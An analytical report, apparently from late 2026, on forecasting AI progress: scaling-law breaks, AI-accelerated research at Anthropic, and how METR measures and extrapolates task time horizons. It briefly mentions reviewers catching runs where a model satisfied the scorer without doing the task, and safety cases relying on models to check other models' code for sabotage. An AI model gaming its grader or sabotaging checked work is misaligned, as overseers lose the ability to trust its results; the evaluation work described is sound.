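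This would explain how the overall trend could stay straight despite two underlying changes. From 2024, OpenAI's models improved mostly by using more tokens effectively, while the base models did not improve. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, and if the other gains slowed at the same time, the total could keep rising at its old pace. METR presents this explanation, which depends on that coincidence, as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

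The indices could also be hiding a break. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that the indices may tend to produce straight lines because benchmark designers respond to what models can do and developers respond to benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which would make a break easier to miss.

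In Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.225 for an unreleased model, which is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. The evidence that the decline has sped up is much weaker if unreleased models are left out. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in the autumn, has a loss of 0.237, so the rate since April is between 0.02 and 0.03 a year, depending on the exact release date.

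METR agrees that Anthropic's loss appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. It thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. This fits the delayed-work explanation, because a company with no backlog should show a smaller acceleration. It also suggests that the sevenfold change is partly specific to one company and a poor basis for forecasting the whole industry.

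### AI doing part of the research

Using AI models to do AI research could have a more lasting effect on progress than a new dataset or training method. If the models speed up the research, each improvement could make the next one come sooner, and any trend fitted to the period when humans did most of the research would increasingly underestimate progress.

METR investigated this at Anthropic, with much greater access than outsiders normally have. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant as a whole.

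The public part includes a graph of Anthropic's capability scores, which show progress at roughly twice the earlier pace. According to dprkay, who redrew the graph in several ways, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. One version, which also fits the points well, shows a single jump when the Mythos series of models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A larger model could explain the jump, and AI help with research could explain the steeper slope, but the same few points are consistent with several such explanations.

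In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. People attributed the first speed-up to reinforcement learning and the second to AI coding agents, yet neither company has sped up twice. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If coding agents had caused the second speed-up, OpenAI should show one too, since it also has strong agents.

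Other evidence that AI is helping with AI research is more direct. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone would then make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But code is only one input to a better model, and doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress if compute for experiments is scarce. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because late reinforcement learning changes the slope of the curve once, while research by AI could keep increasing it.

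### Detecting the change in time

One approach is to build the break into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the formula is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or error and x is the scale, such as compute. The break lies at d, and f sets how gradual it is. When x is well below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1, so the part of the loss above the floor a falls with exponent c₀. When x is well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. Each further break adds three constants. This form extrapolated considerably better than simpler ones across a large collection of tasks, and it can describe curves that change direction.

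The formula works when the data already include part of the break. For a fairly sharp break (c₁ = 0.3, f = 0.2), the reducible part of the loss is 4% lower than the old law predicts at the break and 28% lower at three times that scale. At a third of the break's scale, the difference is 0.025%, which ordinary variation between training runs would hide completely. Data from before the break therefore fit the formula about equally well with d at almost any larger scale, or with no break at all. With enough points from after the break, the formula can estimate the new slope. But it assumes that one recipe produced all the points, and most of the changes above moved developers from one recipe to another.

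In OpenAI's data, a change in the trend could have taken months to detect. After February 2026, the new line separates from the old one by about 0.011 a month. GPT-4.5 was 0.026 below o3, which came out two months later, so differences of that size were normal even in the flat years. The bend took more than two months to produce a gap that large, and the first model after it could have looked like normal variation. OpenAI's own staff would have needed several models to be sure the trend had changed. Outsiders learned of the bend in November, nine months after it began.

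A forecaster can instead monitor for under-coverage by counting how often new models exceed a published bound. Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary is suited to this because it has a stated target coverage of 98%. If the boundary still holds and models are independent, the chance that two or more of the next ten exceed it is 1.6%, so two would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm. If a new method raises the true rate of exceedance to 20%, the second exceedance will come at the tenth model on average. A leaderboard with hundreds of entries adds ten models within days, but at the rate in OpenAI's data, which contain 13 models in about four years, ten models would take about three years.

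Coverage stays at 98% until the training method changes, so good coverage is no evidence that a break is far off. After a break, the alarm shows that the old bound has failed but doesn't provide a new one. Faster detection is also less reliable, as the frequent false alarms from Ho and colleagues' method showed. The forecaster also has to monitor the right quantity, since tracking only OpenAI's loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and tracking only the Epoch index would have missed the change in pretraining in 2026.

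Developers can do better than this because they know about a new recipe before they use it at full scale. They normally try it on small models first, and a few of these runs can be enough to update the scaling law, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues found for dataset changes. The small runs would not reveal what later reinforcement learning will add, but they would at least show that the old loss forecast no longer applies.

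Outside forecasters depend on what developers disclose. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, which dprkay takes from METR's graph, public models were about three months behind the company's best internal model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs and how the company divides its compute. Both figures could change before any benchmark score does, which would give forecasters a reason to distrust the old trend before a model departs from it.

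## How task time horizons are measured

METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability in hours of skilled human work, which is easier to interpret than a loss of 0.76 or an index score of 150, since neither number shows what a model can do. The hours describe how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model takes, because AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR relied on a time horizon estimate when it judged the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be very low, so an error in the measurement can affect a safety conclusion.

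### Tasks, people and runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each. A computer can score every task.

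| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

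To time the longer tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimated the length. The measured length depends on who does the work. On a few problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

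Each AI model then attempts every task several times (eight in the original study, six in more recent work), using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR converts each score into a pass or a fail. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached after about eight hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

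### The curve and a worked example

METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

p(t) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant h is the length at which that chance is 50%, so it is the time horizon itself. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

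p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The bracketed term in the formula equals 1/4 when p = 0.8, and 15 is about a quarter of 59, so β must be close to 1. With β = 1, the formula gives a 90% horizon of 59/9, or about 6.6 minutes, and the curve predicts success on about 20% of four-hour tasks.

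The actual results were much less smooth. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours and on none that take two to four. The curve predicts about 40% for a 90-minute task and 25% for a three-hour one. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the best models' horizons moved through in 2025. METR had also published the tasks' topics, so a developer could train on similar problems, even unintentionally. One or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably.

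A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs therefore add little information, and the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

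### How uncertain one measurement is

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To calculate such an interval, METR repeatedly takes random samples from its data, first choosing groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each sample and reports the range of the middle 95% of the resulting horizon estimates.

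The upper end is so high because the suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. If a model passes nearly every task, the data set a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had human completion times for only five of those 31, and no task took longer than 30 hours. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

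METR measured some models with both the original and the enlarged suite, which also provides a rough test of the intervals. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Six of the seven models with published estimates from both suites had new estimates inside their old 95% intervals. But most of the tasks were in both suites, so the new estimates should be closer to the old ones than estimates from entirely new tasks would be.

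In January 2026, the published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original study, wrote in a note for METR that month that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a task suite that is too easy raises every model's horizon. For the same reason, METR trusts the growth rate more than any single estimate.

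### METR's audit of its own modelling

In March 2026 METR published an audit by Alexander Barry of how other reasonable analysis choices would have affected these estimates. METR had just corrected a mistake in the fitting program, a penalty on steep curves that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a quarter.

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect on recent models |
|---|---|
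| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower; 80% horizon up to twice as long |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon 40% lower; most other models within 5 to 10% |
| Noise in the human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The published intervals already include the uncertainty from task selection but not the other three effects.

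The shape of the curve matters because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, and models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises confident mistakes heavily. A failure adds 6.9 to the penalty if the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success, but only 3.0 if it gave 95%. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

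Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. To see which method predicted best, Barry left out one group of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on that group. The best method used METR's curve with a single slope shared by all models, so estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

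About 15% of the tasks are public. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost the whole difference comes from a few RE-Bench problems, so a handful of tasks can change a frontier model's horizon by several hours. Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded on these problems, while Opus 4.5 succeeded at most half the time. Opus 4.6 might have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation work in other tests.

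The human times are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks, which is at the very bottom of the published interval. Barry considers these figures very uncertain.

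Nearly all these changes lower the 50% horizon. If a safety case argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, overestimating the horizon is the cautious error. But METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, which biases its human times, and therefore the horizons, downward. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. In the same analysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. It is therefore unclear whether METR's estimates are too high or too low overall.

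### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps of ability

METR's curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a single curve for all models, which could never fall but otherwise took its shape from the data.

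The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

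The result still matters for future models, because the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 50 to 200 hours are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could let a model complete tasks across that whole range, and its time horizon would appear to jump.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has an agreed interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd. Lewis also points out that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points it gains in its overall score on METR's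 tasks. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and explosive growth when plotted as horizons, and the data cannot show which scale is right.

In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, one of the benchmark's creators argues that the choice of axis is not arbitrary, because a task at one level of complexity naturally breaks down into several tasks at the level below. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If every level multiplies the time in this way, the logarithm of time is a natural measure of complexity. A model with twice the horizon also may not feel twice as useful, because its user has to step in half as often but has more work to understand and correct each time.

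Nguyen and Fithian's results also partly support METR. Their method also gives each model an ability score based on its odds of success, without converting the score to human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where the conversion to minutes is poor. Lewis responds to results of this kind by arguing that the odds of passing a set of test tasks are not the same as general capability.

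Lewis is right about distances, but the order of models alone is enough for many of the judgments in a safety case. To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer needs to know only whether it ranks at or above models that can do the dangerous thing. The size of the remaining margin, however, depends on the scale. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared a projected upper limit of about 13 hours with a level of 20 hours that it still considered safe. The safe level is about 1.5 times the projected limit, but the difference in ability could be large or almost zero, depending on how steeply difficulty rises between those lengths. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight in that range, but it is based on few tasks there, and no person has completed most of them under timed conditions.

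### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

Some uses of AI need far more than 50% or 80% reliability. Kwa notes that certain tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. A safety case that relies on an AI model to do something correctly, such as checking another model's code for sabotage, needs similarly high reliability, and the model's 50% horizon gives no assurance of it.

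The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model, but the result means very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with h = 59 minutes and β close to 1, has a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR's figures put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at roughly 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6 and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. By this calculation, the newer and much stronger model is less reliable, because its curve is flatter, partly due to a few failures on easy tasks. Because only two constants determine the whole curve, better results on hard tasks can even lower the estimated success rate on easy ones.

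Kwa estimates that a direct measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 300 is only just enough to show that the true rate is above 99%. Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones, because repeated runs usually give the same result. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If each band covered a factor of four in length, measuring from one second to 30 hours would take about 2,500 tasks, whereas METR's whole suite has 228.

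The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them have broken instructions or a wrong scoring rule, even a perfect model scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so METR expects horizons at high reliability to do so too, but it has no measurements to confirm this.

For a dangerous capability the problem is reversed, because a model that usually fails may still be dangerous. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. A cyberattack can resemble scientific discovery if the attacker loses little by failing. GPT-5's results suggest that a 10% success rate may mean the model nearly always succeeds on one target in ten and never on the rest, in which case an attacker gains more from trying many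 targets than from trying one target many times.

The relevant figure would then be a 10% horizon, which is even harder to measure for the best models. For Opus 4.6 the formula gives more than 450 hours, 15 times the length of the longest task in the suite. A developer that sets a capability threshold at a 50% horizon therefore has to argue separately that occasional success on much longer tasks would be tolerable.

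## Extrapolating the time-horizon trend

METR plots the time horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon grows by the same factor every month:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. To extrapolate, a forecaster takes the horizon of the best current model, chooses a value for d, and calculates when models should be able to complete tasks of a given length.

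### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, points out that the four-month figure came from only six models. In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with its enlarged task suite. Kinniment and colleagues have since tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and in November 2026 they reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

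| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time in days (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) |
| Original suite | since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) |
| Enlarged suite | since 2023 | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Original suite | since 2024 | 109 |
| Enlarged suite | since 2024 | 89 |
| New tasks, November 2026 | latest estimate | about 110 |

Trends fitted from later starting years have shorter doubling times, which suggests that progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different benchmarks, also shows a faster pace from early 2024. But enlarging the task suite shortened the doubling time over the same period, because it lowered older models' horizons and raised newer models' horizons. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

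The November doubling time is no shorter than the 89 days METR found in January. It is evidence that the fast pace continued, but the two estimates use different tasks, so the small difference between them doesn't mean much. Both are much faster than the original headline rate. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by 10.

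Estimates over short periods also change quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Five months later, METR's figure for the two years together was 109 days on the original tasks, shorter than either earlier estimate.

### Scoring the 2025 trend as a forecast

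Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The table projects the horizon forward from there at both growth rates METR had published by March 2025, and compares the projections with later measurements.

| Model | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 18 min |
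| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 h 23 min | 4 h 39 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 h | 7 h | 12 h |
| Best public model, by November 2026 | 8 h | 36 h | 27 h |

Forecasts that assumed a seven-month doubling time were too low for every model, and by 2026 they were too low by a factor of between three and four. Underestimating capability is the dangerous error for a safety case. Forecasts that assumed a four-month doubling time erred in both directions but were never off by more than a factor of 1.7, which is a good result over 21 months in which the best horizon grew almost thirtyfold.

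It is less impressive as a test of METR's method, because METR had presented the faster rate only as a possibility. A reader in March 2025 who wanted one number would most likely have used the seven-month doubling time. A more careful reader could have used both rates to get a range, which for November 2026 is 8 to 36 hours. The outcome fell within that range, but the top of the range is more than four times the bottom.

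The old rate was still in use in early 2026. Cotra noted that extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

The task suite also changed twice during the test. METR measured the first two models in the table on the original suite, Opus 4.6 on the enlarged one, and the November models on new tasks. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5 has a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, so even the four-month forecast was about 30% too low on those tasks. The errors in the table therefore combine forecast errors with the effects of changing the tasks, and nobody can fully separate the two. METR has had little choice about changing the suite. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged version as nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

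### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. That would take roughly 9 months at the November rate, until autumn 2027, or 18 months at the old rate, until mid-2028.

The forecast also depends on the starting level. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, a systematic error in human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The table shows the months until the best horizon reaches 167 hours, allowing for that error.

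| True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours (2.3 times longer than measured) | 5 | 10 |
| 27 hours (as measured) | 9 | 18 |
| 12 hours (2.3 times shorter than measured) | 14 | 27 |

An error in the estimated time horizon shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of doublings, however distant the target is. An error of a factor of 2.3 shifts it by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. For a target only two or three doublings away, the two errors matter about equally, so a developer planning safeguards a year ahead has to allow for both.

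### How measurement choices affect the slope

If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all too long by the same factor, its fitted line would move up but keep the same slope. The growth rate can therefore be reliable even if every individual time horizon is unreliable.

ErnestScribbler tested this by including the uncertainty in how long each task takes humans, which METR treats as known. The re-analysis accounts for failed attempts, tasks that only one or two people tried, and tasks where nobody succeeded and METR used an estimate. The intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the November rate, a 10% change in the doubling time moves the projected date for reaching a horizon of one working month by less than a month.

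ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that could change the slope, and has asked METR for the data needed to do so. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, its recorded times are too short for long tasks relative to short ones. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. If an average contractor would take twice the recorded time on tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon, but the times near GPT-4's horizon are right, the corrected figure would be 8.7 doublings, or one every 4.0 months.

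Errors in estimating how long tasks take can distort the measured doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using separate estimates of how long each software bug takes to fix, and found a doubling time of under three months. They attributed the shorter doubling time to those estimates rather than to faster progress on that kind of work.

The slope of the trend is robust to errors in the human completion times, but somewhat less robust to the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler varied the times but not the tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days.

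The growth rate may also depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. METR has described the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar, but a reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they had begun to diverge. Figures for two models are consistent with this. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten months later, the 50% horizon rose from 92 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.3 months, while the 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to about 70, doubling every 5.3 months. Two models are weak evidence, especially as Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is very uncertain. Another reader in the same discussion reports that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. Even so, a safety case that depends on reliable performance should not use the 50% trend's growth rate without checking that it applies.

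*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that a straight line on a logarithmic scale would appear almost automatically. In the fitted S-curve, each additional solved task multiplies the horizon by a roughly constant factor. METR also mostly tests models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers train on similar tasks. These conditions could explain why the points lie on a line, but not how steep the line is. The continued progress was also not guaranteed, because developers could have stopped finding extra tasks to solve.

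*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which models could cross with little real improvement. This can't explain the recent speed-up, because horizons grew faster after they had left that range. They had taken nearly two years to rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to an hour, doubling every 5.7 months.

### Will the doubling time stay the same?

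Whether past growth was measured correctly is a separate matter from whether it will continue. A simple way to describe the possibilities is to let each doubling take r times as long as the one before. With r = 1 the growth is exponential. With r below 1 it is faster than exponential, and with r above 1 it slows down. If the next doubling takes d months, n doublings take:

time = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

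The following dates start from 27 hours in November 2026, with a next doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) | 200,000 hours (a hundred working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last (r = 0.8) | July 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| the same time (r = 1) | September 2027 | October 2028 | September 2030 |
| 25% more time than the last (r = 1.25) | November 2027 | June 2030 | October 2046 |

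Changing one constant therefore moves the last date from 2028 to 2046, but moves the date for the working month by only four months. With r = 0.8, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 18 months. This is a property of the formula, and it suggests that such a curve deserves little trust near its end.

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI now does part of the research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much extra research such a doubling would take. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

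Capability improves through more training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and compute matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra roughly guesses that labour must increase tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. If better models keep raising this figure, each doubling of the time horizon should arrive sooner than the last.

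METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this process, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public evidence is weak because it comes from one company's internal index, and Mowshowitz concedes that the company's public models alone could show just a single jump. The time horizons also have not shown compounding, since their doubling time was no shorter in November than in January. Compounding might appear later, because public models lag behind internal ones by some months.

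One faster-than-exponential curve has already failed. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter read the *AI 2027* scenario's graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026. This counts against that curve and its starting point more than against faster-than-exponential growth in general.

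*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for faster growth on other grounds. METR uses a 50% success rate for tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. If skilled people complete only 30% of week-long tasks, a model that completes 30% has matched them but still falls short of METR's threshold. If the horizon is instead defined as the longest task length at which the model matches people, it grows faster than METR's and becomes unlimited once the model matches people at every length. The figure in the title is partly a joke about this, but it also shows how much such a measure depends on good data about human performance, which METR lacks for its longest tasks.

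The case for a slowdown is that developers cannot keep increasing reinforcement learning compute as quickly as they have. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 largely to a rapid increase in this compute from a low base. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising its total compute by only 9%. Once the share is 50%, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Reinforcement learning compute can then grow only about as fast as total compute, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. The post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even with that slowdown, two years at the faster pace would have made horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend.

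The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown. The individual measurements are less clear, because they come from different tasks and the February one is very uncertain. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every eight months, which would be slower than the original trend. Starting instead from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the February interval, would give a doubling about every four months. Reinforcement learning is also no longer the only source of fast progress, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

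*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues against extrapolating at all. It fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's data from the enlarged suite. All four describe the past about equally well and have nearly identical scores for predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ greatly. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early data would greatly change where the ceiling falls. METR describes the problem fairly, but the problem is a reason to be unsure about a ceiling rather than to assume there isn't one.

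I would not abandon extrapolation, because the growth curves in the table above hardly differ over the next two or three doublings.

Forecasts up to about a year ahead depend more on the current time horizon and its growth rate than on the shape of the curve. Longer-range forecasts depend mainly on a constant that nobody can yet estimate.

### Other domains and ordinary work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR's tasks are nearly all technical, so that prediction needs evidence from other sources.

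METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, often with less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends, but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A domain where horizons are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the November rate and almost four at the old one, provided it improves equally fast. Other domains may not share the recent speed-up. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning.

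Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. They found that even within software, models did worse on messier tasks, although the trend over time was similar. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

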